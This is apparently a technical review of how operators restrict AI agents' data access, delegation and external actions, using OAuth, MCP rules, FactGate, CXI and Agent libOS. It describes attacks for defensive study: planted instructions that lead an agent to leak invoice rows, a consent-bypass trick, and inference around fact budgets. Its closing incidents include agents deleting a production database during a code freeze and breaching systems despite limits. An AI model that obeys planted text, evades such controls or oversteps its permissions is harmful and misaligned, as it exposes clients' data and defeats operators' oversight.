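The service account creates a second problem. A trainee who has no access to a client's file can ask the agent to summarise it, and the database will return the file because the agent's account has access. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

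Narasimha would solve this with token exchange, a feature of OAuth. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access without sharing a password. A gateway exchanges the employee's token for a narrower one that identifies both the employee and the agent. The database then allows access only to data that both may read. If the employee may open 30 clients' files and the agent may read all invoices but no mailboxes, the new token covers the invoices of those 30 clients. That still includes 29 clients whose invoices aren't needed for the report, so someone has to narrow the token further for the task.

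Narasimha also keeps most credentials away from the agent. The tool servers behind the gateway hold them, and the isolated environments where the agent runs its own code get none. The read-only roles that Narasimha proposes let an agent read most settings but not stored passwords and keys, which it could use to gain further access.

### Six ways to draw the boundary

An operator can narrow access along several dimensions, and each leaves a gap if the operator uses it alone.

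| Limit | Setting for the quarterly report | What the agent could still read with this limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Customer and finance databases, competitor's website | Every record in both databases |
| Row | This client, this quarter | The client's bank details |
| Field | Amounts and dates only | Amounts and dates for every client |
| Purpose | Preparing this report | Anything that someone could describe as relevant |
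| Time | Access ends after one hour | As much as it can copy in an hour |
| Network destination | The gateway and the competitor's website | Any data that those two will return |

Purpose is the hardest limit to enforce because a database receives a query without the reason for it. In practice, someone approves a purpose and then has to translate it into sources, rows and fields that software can check.

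Narasimha blocks all network connections by default and allows only a short list of hosts. The list has to use names, such as the competitor's web address, because the numerical addresses behind them change. It also restricts where the agent can send data. The open web isn't on the list, so a task that needs it has to go through a proxy that inspects the traffic and get a person's approval.

### Passing on less authority

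When the report agent hands the charts to a second agent, the second agent should receive less access than the first. OAuth's token exchange can record who delegated to whom, but Muruaga points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow anything. In his system, the gateway calculates what each new agent may do by combining the delegating agent's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

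$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{delegator}} \cap P_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{delegator}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

$P$ is a set of permissions, which shrinks at each step. The gateway applies the first rule separately to resources, types of action and classes of data. For example, if the report agent may read invoices and finance rows, and the chart agent's role permits finance rows and staff statistics, the chart agent gets only the finance rows. $X$ is the set of forbidden combinations of actions, which grows as prohibitions accumulate.

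This calculation requires a central service at every delegation. Some tokens avoid that by letting the holder narrow them without contacting the issuer. Birgisson and colleagues introduced a well-known version, the macaroon, in 2014. The issuer starts with a secret key $K$ and computes a signature with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a key. Each added condition $c_i$ produces a new signature from the previous one:

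$$t_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{id}), \qquad t_i = \text{HMAC}(t_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Suppose the report agent holds a token with the condition "this client only". It adds "finance rows only" and "expires at 10:30", computes the new signature, and sends the result to the chart agent. The chart agent can add more conditions in the same way. To remove one, it would need the signature from before that condition was added, and nobody can compute $t_{i-1}$ from $t_i$. The database has $K$, so it can recalculate the whole chain and check every condition. The protection depends on the report agent keeping the original token to itself.

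Zhu and Wang describe a newer design for AI agents, Attenuating Authorization Tokens, in which a holder can restrict the tools, arguments, lifetime and number of further delegations. They also explain why such tokens can't limit a total. If a token permits "at most 100 records", the report agent can give a copy to each of four sub-agents, and together they can read 400 without any of them widening its token. AIP, another protocol they describe, has the same limitation with money. Its tokens carry a dollar ceiling that shrinks with each delegation, but the ceiling applies to each token separately, so other software has to keep the running total.

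### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. The current version, the fifth, came out on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The MCP blog lists no newer version.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes access control optional, and its rules apply only to tool servers that agents reach over the web. A server running on the employee's own computer takes its credentials from that computer's settings, and these credentials may well include the employee's full login.

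If the finance database sits behind a web server that follows the rules, the report agent gets access as follows:

1. The agent's software, the client, sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and should name the permissions, or scopes, that the request needs.
2. The client asks an authorization server for a token with those scopes. It must identify the finance server as the place where it will use the token.
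3. The employee approves, and the authorization server issues the token.
4. The client repeats the request with the token. The finance server must check that the token is meant for it and must reject any other.
5. If a later request needs another scope, the finance server refuses and names it, and the client can ask for a new token.

The check in step 4 stops someone who steals a token for the finance server from using it on the mail server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbid a server from forwarding the token it received to another service. If the finance server needs data from the payroll system, it has to get a separate token. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* give the reasons. The payroll system might assume that the finance server had already checked a forwarded token, its log might name the wrong caller, and a client could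 use the token to bypass the finance server's rate limits.

The same guidance describes how an attacker can exploit a go-between server that connects many clients to a service, such as a cloud storage provider, under a single identity. An employee approves the connection once, and the provider stores a cookie in the employee's browser recording the approval. The attacker then registers a new client with the go-between and sends the employee a link. When the employee clicks it, the provider finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the employee's files. To prevent this, the go-between must ask for the employee's consent separately for every client.

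MCP's rules are stricter about where a token works than about how much access it gives. Clients *should* request only the scopes they need, but the specification doesn't require this. If the server doesn't name any scopes in step 1, the client requests all those on the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, but if a server publishes every scope it supports, the client will request them all. A single scope can also be broad. The specification's example, "files:read", doesn't identify any particular file.

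Scopes also accumulate. In step 5, the client asks for its earlier scopes together with the missing one:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup S_{\text{missing}}$$

This prevents the agent from losing access it still needs elsewhere. But if the report agent starts with invoices, then needs contracts for one check and credit notes for another, it ends up with access to all three, because no step in the procedure removes its access to the contracts. The specification recommends short-lived tokens, which limit the damage if someone steals one, though a client may also hold a refresh token that renews its access.

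Official guidance on agent identity is at an earlier stage, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet issued finished requirements. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft discusses how organisations should identify and control agents that work with little supervision, and proposes a project to adapt existing access systems to them. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

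### Why permission for each query doesn't limit the total

A database with row-level security checks every query and hides the rows that the user may not see, but it doesn't track how many rows the user has read across queries. If an agent may read any customer's record but only 50 per query, it can collect 10,000 records with 200 permitted queries.

Simple counters help, but they don't accurately measure how much data an agent has reached. A cap on queries counts an answer of one row the same as an answer of 10,000. A cap on rows counts an average over a million salaries as a single row, and it counts the same page twice if the agent reads it twice.

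Wu (2026), in *FactGate*, counts distinct facts instead. FactGate is a gateway between agents and a company's reporting database. A person approves a task together with the tables, rows and fields it may use, and the task gets three budgets:

- Result facts are the distinct values that the agent receives.
- Dependency facts are the distinct rows and values behind those answers, including values that the agent never sees. An average salary for 1,000 employees is one result fact, but it depends on 1,000 salaries.
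- Outcome facts are the distinct conditions that the agent has tested, such as "department is S", plus one for each distinct combination of query and answer.

For each budget $X$, FactGate keeps a set $K_X$ of the facts already charged. If a new query involves the facts $F_X$, it may release its answer only if the new ones fit under the limit $B_X$ in all three budgets:

$$|K_X| + |F_X \setminus K_X| \le B_X$$

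Wu works through an example with a five-row table. Each row has an identifier, a department and an amount, and three rows belong to department S. The limits are 6 result facts, 12 dependency facts and 7 outcome facts.

| Query | Charge (result / dependency / outcome) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and amounts in department S | 6 / 12 / 2 | 6 / 12 / 2 |
| The same data as two queries, one per column | 0 / 0 / 2 | 6 / 12 / 4 |
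| A page with two of the three rows | 0 / 0 / 1 | 6 / 12 / 5 |
| The first query, limited to amounts above 5 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 6 / 12 / 7 |
| An exact repeat of an earlier query | 0 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 12 / 7 |
| Identifiers and amounts in department T | Refused | 6 / 12 / 7 |

The first query returns three rows with two values each, which makes 6 result facts. Each row also adds four dependency facts, for a total of 12: its existence, its department (which the database had to read to apply the filter), its identifier and its amount. The 2 outcome facts are the condition "department is S" and the combination of this query with its answer. Splitting the query or paging through its results yields no new data, so only the outcome budget changes. The query about department T needs rows that haven't been counted against the task's budget, and FactGate refuses it.

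FactGate updates all three budgets in one atomic step before it releases each answer, much as a spending cap reserves money before a call. A task and all its delegates share the same sets. If the chart agent repeats one of the report agent's queries, nothing is deducted, but anything new it asks for is deducted from the common budget. Starting more agents therefore doesn't increase the allowance. A person has to approve every delegation, so FactGate doesn't suit an agent that creates sub-agents on its own.

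Wu compared FactGate with row-level security on a scripted sequence of 100 queries that looked up receipts, turned pages and repeated calculations. Row-level security answered all 100 because it has no cumulative limit. Wu set FactGate's budgets at about 70% of the distinct facts in the sequence. It answered 36 queries, refused the 37th and released nothing afterwards. In a smaller pilot, Wu gave ordinary counters of rows and queries the same 70% allowance in their own units. Whatever the order of the queries, the agent reached all 18 dependency facts under these counters, compared with 12 under FactGate. The pilot's data set was tiny, but it illustrates how an agent can use a 70% allowance on a mixture of new and repeated data and still reach every fact.

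### What FactGate costs

FactGate can count facts only for queries whose effects it can calculate exactly. After Wu finalized the set of supported operations, a language model wrote 40 queries, and FactGate accepted 22 of them (55%). It rejects queries that use "or", divide one number by another, or contain another query. On TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, it accepted none of the 22 query templates. Wu measured only whether FactGate accepted a query, not whether the query answered the question correctly.

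Accepted queries took 21.8 to 144 times as long as the same queries sent directly to the database:

| Query | Direct | Through FactGate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rows of 16 columns | 0.9 ms | 130 ms | 144 |
| 100,000 rows of 16 columns | 174 ms | 3.8 s | 21.8 |
| Three summary rows that depend on 1.2 million facts | 30 ms | 2.5 s | 80.8 |

The highest ratio matters least, because an extra tenth of a second hardly affects an agent that already waits seconds for a model's reply. Delays of several seconds are more burdensome, and Wu considers the system better suited to batch work than to conversations. All the measurements come from one laptop-class machine. FactGate also works on frozen copies of the data, so it can't support a task that needs an up-to-the-minute account balance.

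### Facts released and facts inferred

FactGate limits the declared facts it releases, but not what someone can infer from them. Suppose an agent is trying to learn an employee's salary, which is a whole number of dollars below about a million. It can ask how many people with that employee's number earn more than $500,000, then halve the range and ask again. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, twenty such questions are enough. Each new threshold uses 2 outcome facts, so the search takes about 40, which is below FactGate's default limit of 128. A lower outcome budget would stop the search earlier, but also stop legitimate reports that use many conditions.

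A refusal also reveals that the answer contained more new facts than the budget had left. FactGate counts refused queries against a separate limit on requests. The default limit is 128 for each delegate, so ten tasks in one family could collect up to 1,280 refusals. Wu adds that the time a refused query takes may also depend on the hidden data, but hasn't measured how much an agent could learn from that timing.

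The limits also cover only one approved task and one frozen copy of the data. If the employee gets approval for a second task, or for the same report after the next update, the count restarts from zero. Somebody could collect the full customer table over several approved tasks, and only the people who approve the tasks could notice.

Setting the size of the budgets is fairly simple for a task that reads named records, because the result budget can equal the number of permitted rows times the number of fields. But if the report agent has to calculate an average over all customers, the dependency budget must cover every value in that calculation. That budget then gives no protection against other queries on the same values, so the outcome budget has to provide most of the protection.

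### When the need becomes clear too late

All these limits require someone to know what the task needs. Suppose the report agent finds that the client's revenue fell by a third. The explanation may be in the credit notes, which nobody listed because nobody expected the drop. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that users can't specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals appear during the work. The Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic donated MCP, likewise expects long tasks to need more privileges as new information arrives.

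An operator can grant broad access at the start, so that the agent never has to stop for permission and the employee doesn't have to predict what it will need. But the agent may then use access the task doesn't require. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which the coding agent Replit deleted a production database, and they attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave a development task write access to production systems. Overly broad read access carries a similar risk of exposing data.

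Alternatively, the agent can start with access to little data and request more as needed. Of the 21 production agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 prompt a person to approve individual actions. A single coding task may produce dozens of these requests, and users begin to approve them without reading them. Many then choose "always allow", which replaces a series of narrow approvals with broad access. Muruaga tested approvals with a simulated human who, unlike a real one, didn't get tired. Even when that simulated human granted every request, agents completed fewer tasks than they did without tight limits.

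Adoption figures are weak evidence that approval works, since companies may offer it because it is easy to build. They do show that companies find approval practical enough to include in most of these products.

In a third approach, software works out the permissions from the task. PACE builds the permission from the user's request, and agents completed nearly as many tasks with it as without it. PAuth, which Zhu and Wang describe, derives permissions for the operations a task implies and ties them to specific values, such as this client's account number. Neither can predict that the agent will need the credit notes if the request doesn't mention them.

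Rules that a model writes can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a system for this purpose, found 70.96% of the necessary rules. A missing rule leaves data exposed if the database allows access by default, but if the database denies access by default, it blocks part of the task and the agent has to ask for permission.

Refusing by default is safer if agents can carry on after a refusal, and Wu found some evidence that they can. In 36 runs with an ordinary agent, FactGate refused one request to list data, and the agent still completed the legitimate part of its task every time. This was a small study in a setting that Wu designed.

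The report agent could combine these approaches by starting with permissions derived from the employee's request, asking for the credit notes when it needs them, and losing that access once the query has run. Removing access after use is the least developed step. Among the 21 production systems, Wang and colleagues found none with a principled way to narrow permissions again after widening them.

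## Controlling what leaves and where it takes effect

An agent that can read only one client's data can still send that data to the wrong place. The report agent must also keep the company's profit margins out of the email. The operator therefore needs a final check before the email goes out.

### The last decision before an external effect

The final check covers the content, the recipient, the environment and the authority behind the action. These take different forms for an email, a database write and a software deployment.

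| | Report email | Database write | Software deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Exact text and attachment | Rows and values that will change | Exact version of the program and its settings |
| Recipient | Every address, including copies | The table and the systems that read it | The machines and users that get the new version |
| Environment | Test server with a dummy inbox, or real mail server | Test copy or production database | Development, staging (a final rehearsal) or production |
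| Authority | The employee's request for this report | Permission to correct these records | An approved change to this program |

The check has to tie all four to the same action. Otherwise an agent could get permission to correct records in the test copy and then use that permission on the production database.

The text of a command may not reveal its effect. A command to delete inactive customers might remove 3 rows from a test database and 3,000 from the production database. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes authorising the effect as well as the command. For a database write, the authorisation would cover the command, its values, the role that runs it and the data it may change. For a change to a program, it covers the starting version and the contents of each affected file before and after. If the starting version changes before the agent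 makes its change, the agent needs a new authorisation. The tested software authorises program changes in this way.

### Authorised exceptions to labels

The report carries the finance rows' label, so it can go to the client only through declassification, which is the deliberate, authorised release of data that its label would otherwise block. A declassification rule should specify which data may leave, who may authorise the release, where the data may go and when. For example, the finance manager might authorise sending this quarter's growth figure to the client's contact.

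The company could relabel the figure so that the client may read it, but then any later email could include it without a new decision. Or it could keep the label and permit one particular email. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that separates these two powers. Changing a label requires a special permission that the agent's ordinary memory tools can't request. A release for one message doesn't change the label, so the next message needs its own release.

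Rules about untrusted data can need exceptions too. Suppose an incoming email asks the company to send the report to a new contact. Anyone could have forged that email, so a strict trust policy would stop the agent from using the address it gives. An exception is reasonable if the address matches the company's own records.

### A checked value for one field

Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, grants such exceptions through typed releases. For the new contact, it would work as follows:

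1. A model finds the address in the incoming email. The address is still untrusted.
2. Trusted code puts the address in a standard form and checks it against the company's list of contacts.
3. If the address passes, the code issues a release for that value, valid only in the recipient field of the email tool.
4. Before the call, a gate checks every field that can change the effect. The choice of tool and any approval need their own authority.
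5. The gate uses up a single-use permission for the call itself, and the call runs.

The rule for fields is

$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D \to X$$

where $W$ is text that an attacker could have written, $X$ is a protected field and $D$ is a typed release. In the paper's main example, a test log names a file that failed. A release allows that name to fill in the file path, but nothing in the log can choose the tool, mark the change as approved or trigger a retry. The agent may still copy the log line into a comment as plain text.

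Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 programming tasks with live models, and agents completed 231 safely. In 73 cases the software couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 the change wasn't authorised, and in 35 an authorised change ran but didn't solve the task. No unauthorised field, effect or call got through. The same was true of the 204 calls that passed the full check on AgentDojo, though with a sample of that size the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%. The models did propose unauthorised fields, which appeared in 196 of 300 proposals in one adversarial test.

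These results assume that the policies are right and that every action passes through the gate. An audit of the policies for 24 kinds of destination found 18 problems, nine of them serious. The problems included approvals given in ordinary language and text fields that accepted too much. An operator writing policies for the first time could easily make similar mistakes. CXI controls what untrusted text may influence but not who may read confidential data, so it wouldn't by itself keep the profit margins out of the email.

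### Permission for one exact message

Agent libOS deals with confidential data. The operator registers each destination with a maximum sensitivity, and the software tracks the labels of everything the agent has read. A message $x$ with label $\ell$ may go to destination $s$ only if

$$\bigl(\text{clear}(s, \ell) \lor \text{release}(x, s, \ell)\bigr) \land \text{integrity}(\ell) \ge m$$

The first part requires the destination to be cleared for such data or a person to have released this message. The second requires the data to meet the action's minimum trust level $m$, and a release cannot waive this requirement.

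If the report is too sensitive to email to the client routinely, a person receives a request to release it. The release applies to one agent, one destination and one exact text, which the software identifies by its fingerprint. The release also has a deadline and lists the versions of the source data. If the agent changes a figure after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the release doesn't apply. The agent can't pass the release to another agent or use it twice. If the connection fails and it's unclear whether the email was sent, the software treats the release as used and doesn't resend the email, just as a ledger keeps an uncertain payment charged.

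Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks through the full system. None of the 119 effects was unauthorised, and the system denied no permitted effect. A simple wrapper around the tools let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. With a live model, all 12 runs of four workflows were safe and successful, but so few runs of one model can't rule out a 20% failure rate. Zhang also switched off several components one at a time, but not the release check, so the tests don't show how much it contributes.

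| | Typed release (CXI) | Single-use release (Agent libOS) |
|---|---|---|
| What it guards against | Untrusted text controlling an action | Confidential data leaving |
| Who decides | Trusted code, by a fixed rule | A person, for each message |
| What it covers | One checked value in one field | One exact message to one destination before a deadline |
| Use in the report email | The new contact's address | The finished report |
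| Main weakness | The rule may accept a bad value | The person may approve a bad message |

An operator could use both systems for the same email. Neither evaluation proves that the released content was right, and the systems cannot stop the client from forwarding it.

### What the approver has to see

In Narasimha's Kubernetes architecture, a gateway holds an action that needs approval and shows a human reviewer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval applies to a hash of the tool and its arguments, and it expires. If the agent changes an argument after the approval, such as the recipient, the hash changes and the gateway requires a new approval.

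A hash of the arguments doesn't show whether the target has changed. The command to delete inactive customers will have the same hash tomorrow, but different customers may be inactive by then. Agent libOS therefore checks the target's state again when it resumes an approved action.

Even when approvers see a tool call's exact arguments, they may not have enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the approver would need the file's history to see the problem.

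The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original limits and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
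| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated the combined effect in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Its advantage over the log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

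Even with every relevant fact on the screen, these volunteers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewers in a company would probably see far fewer unsafe requests and might pay less attention.

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether the software that supplies the facts could work as an automatic gate. With one small model, it cut unsafe effects from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The gate and the volunteers faced different tests, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, the results suggest letting software refuse the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to people.

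### The cost of asking

At 38.6 seconds each, a reviewer would need about 19 minutes to review 30 requests. With the short description, the reviewer would need 8 minutes but would miss more.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether standing rules could reduce this load. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, and a second reviewed only those a model had escalated. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

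The group that reviewed every request approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task, while the group with standing rules approved 66.8% of those it saw. Members of the second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once setup was included.

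Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group that reviewed everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. The comparison between groups is also imperfect, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group alone, and people in that group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for its category.

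Companies can check for careless approval in their own records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of autonomy for agents at banks and similar firms. At one level, the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource it will affect. A bank can't claim to operate at this level if its approval logs show that people accept requests by reflex.

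### More freedom in test systems than in production

An operator can ask for fewer approvals by giving the agent more freedom where mistakes do less harm. Narasimha sets the rules by type of action and environment:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, then a person reviews it |
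| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

Proposing is the most useful tier for routine work. To deploy a new version of a program, the agent edits the files in a shared repository and opens a pull request, which asks for the edits to be accepted. A person reviews and accepts it, and separate software installs the new version, so the agent itself doesn't need deployment access. Similarly, the agent can save the report as a draft in the employee's mailbox for the employee to send.

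Both the gateway and the Kubernetes control interface enforce the ban on deletion in production. The control interface has its own rule against agents deleting running programs, so the ban holds even if someone steals an agent's credentials and bypasses the gateway.

The table works only if the software can identify which environment an action will affect. Narasimha's sample policy treats a system as production if its name starts with "prod-". If an operator lets changes run automatically everywhere else, they would also run automatically on a production system with a different name. A list of development systems would be safer, because the gateway could treat everything else as production. The paper reports no measurements of how well the tiers work.

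### What an operator can undo

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people deciding on permissions care whether they can undo an action. An action is reversible if the operator can restore the earlier state and the action has changed nothing else. It is compensable if a second action can make up for it, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. If neither is possible, it is irreversible.

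The same action can move from one class to another as time passes:

| Action | Reversible until | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Database write | A person or program uses the new value | Correct the value and refund anyone it overcharged |
| Software deployment | The new version serves users or changes data | Restore the old version and repair the data, if a backup exists |
| Report email | It leaves the company's outbox | Send a correction |

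Delayed commitment keeps an action reversible for longer. The company's mail server could hold the report for ten minutes so that the employee can cancel it. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the report in that time. The server should check the release again before sending, because the contact may have changed or the deadline may have passed.

A compensating action offsets an effect after it has happened. Database designers have long paired each step of work that is too long for one transaction with such an action. The compensating action can also fail, and it needs its own authority. Agent libOS doesn't compensate automatically, and Zhang would require a separate permission and audit record for any compensation.

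Returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo its external effects, such as an email it has sent. Agent libOS keeps its record of those effects when it restores the agent, which reduces the risk that the agent will send the email again.

Neither method can recall the report once the email has left the company. The delay is over by then, and a correction only adds a second email. The company can ask the client to delete the first one, but the client may already have read it or passed it on. An email with confidential content therefore has to be checked before it is sent.

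### When another agent reads the ticket

Suppose the report agent opens an internal ticket that reads "Client's profit margin fell to 12%, please check pricing." Everyone with access to the ticket is allowed to see the margin, so the check passes the ticket. The next day, a support agent reads the ticket while answering a question from the client and releases the margin externally by mentioning it in its reply.

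Let $R$ be the people and agents who can read the ticket, and $\text{out}(a)$ everyone to whom agent $a$ can send. The ticket's content can then reach at least

$$R \cup \bigcup_{a \in R} \text{out}(a)$$

If even one agent in $R$ can email clients, the operator has to treat the ticket as a possible release to clients.

If labels stayed attached to the text, a check could stop the support agent's reply. In Agent libOS, messages between agents keep their labels, so passing data through a second agent doesn't declassify it. But an ordinary ticket system stores the text without the label. The operator could either keep confidential figures out of tickets or label everything read from tickets as internal, which would also block some harmless replies.

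Tickets, like saved notes, can also carry planted instructions from one agent to the next. In CXI, copied text counts as untrusted again whenever it reaches another agent or tool that can act. Santos-Grueiro also warns that some comment fields trigger automated programs directly, so an operator has to confirm that a field triggers nothing before allowing free text in it.

Narasimha has the log tools remove passwords and personal data before an agent reads the results. This also limits what reaches the model's provider. If another company runs the model, that company receives everything in the agent's context, even if the agent never sends an email. Agent libOS therefore treats the provider as a destination for data, with its own limit on how sensitive that data may be.

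## What goes wrong when only some stages are covered

The table sets the eight stages of an action against the five limits, so that an operator who has built some of these controls can see which stages they don't cover. "Enforce" means that software outside the model can refuse the step because of that limit. "Record" means that the stage supplies something an earlier or later check can use, but a refusal there would come too soon or too late. "Neither" means that the stage has no bearing on the limit.

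| Stage | Lineage | Cap on tool calls | Cap on cost | Data boundary | Release scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task received | Enforce | Neither | Neither | Record | Record |
| Data retrieved | Enforce | Record | Enforce | Enforce | Record |
| Tool chosen | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce | Record | Record |
| Arguments filled in | Enforce | Neither | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce |
| Call executed | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce | Record | Enforce |
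| Result read back | Enforce | Record | Enforce | Enforce | Record |
| Memory written or work delegated | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce |
| Output released | Enforce | Neither | Record | Neither | Enforce |

A database query falls under several rows of the table, because the agent chooses it, fills it in and runs it like any other call. The table lists the check on the data itself under "data retrieved".

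Lineage is marked "Enforce" in every row because a check can refuse any step without a record of its origin, but the check can't verify that the record is correct.

Delegation is the only stage where all five limits can block something, so starting a sub-agent without its parent's limits loosens all five at once. The table applies when the operator controls the software at every stage. If a vendor runs the agent and only passes on its logs, every "Enforce" in the table becomes "Record".

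### Removing one control at a time

Suppose the report agent has all five limits. It may make up to 20 tool calls and spend up to $10. It may read only one client's records for one quarter. It may email only that client's contact, and it must leave out the profit margins. Software holds back any report that contains a figure with no source.

If the operator keeps the lineage record but removes the hold, the model can write in an email that the client's revenue grew 8%, although no query returned that figure. The email goes to the right person, contains no margins and cost 40 cents to produce, so it breaks none of the other four limits. The next morning the operator can show that the figure had no source, but by then the client may have quoted it to its bank.

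Suppose the hold is restored, but the release scope no longer limits what the agent may change. While correcting the client's address, the agent runs a command that deletes every inactive customer. Neither budget stops it, because the command uses only one of the 20 calls and perhaps two cents of the $10, and neither budget measures what a call does to the outside world. If the operator had only the cost cap, the agent could also send the same email 500 times, at two cents a step, before the $10 ran out.

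Limiting what the agent can read makes a leak smaller but doesn't prevent it. If the agent can send to anyone, it can still give the client the profit margins, or follow an instruction planted on the price page and send the invoices to a stranger. The data boundary keeps the data of the employee's other 29 clients out of this leak. But if the employee runs the same report for all 30, each task can leak its own client's data, so together they can expose every client.

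Delegation can also bypass the report agent's limits, even if the agent itself stays within them. Suppose it hands the charts to a second agent that starts with the operator's default settings: 20 calls, $10 and a service account that can read every client's records. Asked to show how the client compares with its peers, the chart agent queries every other client's records and returns a picture. The report agent's own record contains one delegation and no query outside its boundary. If the picture has no labels, the release check has nothing to match, and the email gives the client other companies' figures. Each such sub-agent would also add 20 calls and $10 to what the task can use.

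### A time limit that nothing enforced

In these examples, the operator knows which control is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues, however, found a limit in their own software that looked complete but did very little.

Their software came with 69 ready-made loops, each with a plan file that declared a maximum running time. The software checked that the number was valid, filled in a default if it was missing, displayed it before the run and recorded it afterwards. But it compared the limit with the clock only before each attempt, so an attempt that had already started could run past the limit. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300, until an unrelated default elsewhere in the software stopped it.

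Fixing this exposed a second fault, which was that most of the time limits were too short for real agents. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or 6 seconds each. The demonstration worker in the team's tests needed only about 0.4 seconds per attempt, but real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per turn over 31 measured turns, and the slowest turn took 270.6 seconds. Nobody had noticed the problem because the limits weren't being enforced. If they had been, most real jobs would have run out of time in their first or second attempt.

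The team now allows 90 seconds per attempt, based on the 75th percentile of the measured times. They decided against using the slowest time because that limit could never stop a run before the cap on attempts did.

Based on this experience, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose asking, for every declared limit, which test fails if someone deletes the code that enforces it. If none does, the limit is only a label. When they deliberately remove the new time check, a run with a 2-second limit lasts 60.1 seconds and their test fails, as it should.

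An operator could apply this to each of the 25 cells marked "Enforce" in the table above. For the rule on recipients, a test could use the email tool to send a message to a forbidden address on a test server, and pass only if nothing arrives. The operator then switches the rule off and runs the test again. If it still passes, the operator has no evidence yet that the rule works, because either something else blocked the email or the test never reached the rule.

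A test's expected value must come from the stated rule rather than from the code's output. For another time setting, the team had written a test that expected the value their code produced. That value broke the rule, so the test passed despite the mistake, which went unnoticed until a reviewer checked the code against the rule across many settings.

They found similar gaps elsewhere in the system. They had proved that any change to their log would be detectable, but the proof relied on a chain of fingerprints that the software never wrote through four releases. Conversely, the software enforced a list of forbidden actions that two of the seven programs assembling the agent's instructions left out, so an agent could waste an attempt on a change that the software then rejected.

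Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found similar gaps. Their approval, cancellation and timeout functions did not reliably keep actions from taking effect.

### Three incidents and the stages they left open

The deletion test works only for limits that somebody declared and routes that somebody thought of. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, people relied on a boundary that was weaker than they believed.

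| Incident | Assumed boundary | What stood behind it | Open stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a production database, July 2025 | No changes to production during a code freeze | An instruction to the agent | Call executed |
| Anthropic's security evaluations, disclosed July 2026 | No internet access | A statement in the prompt | Call executed |
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, July 2026 | No internet access and no contact between agents | Network controls, with a shared package service as an exception | Data retrieved, memory written |

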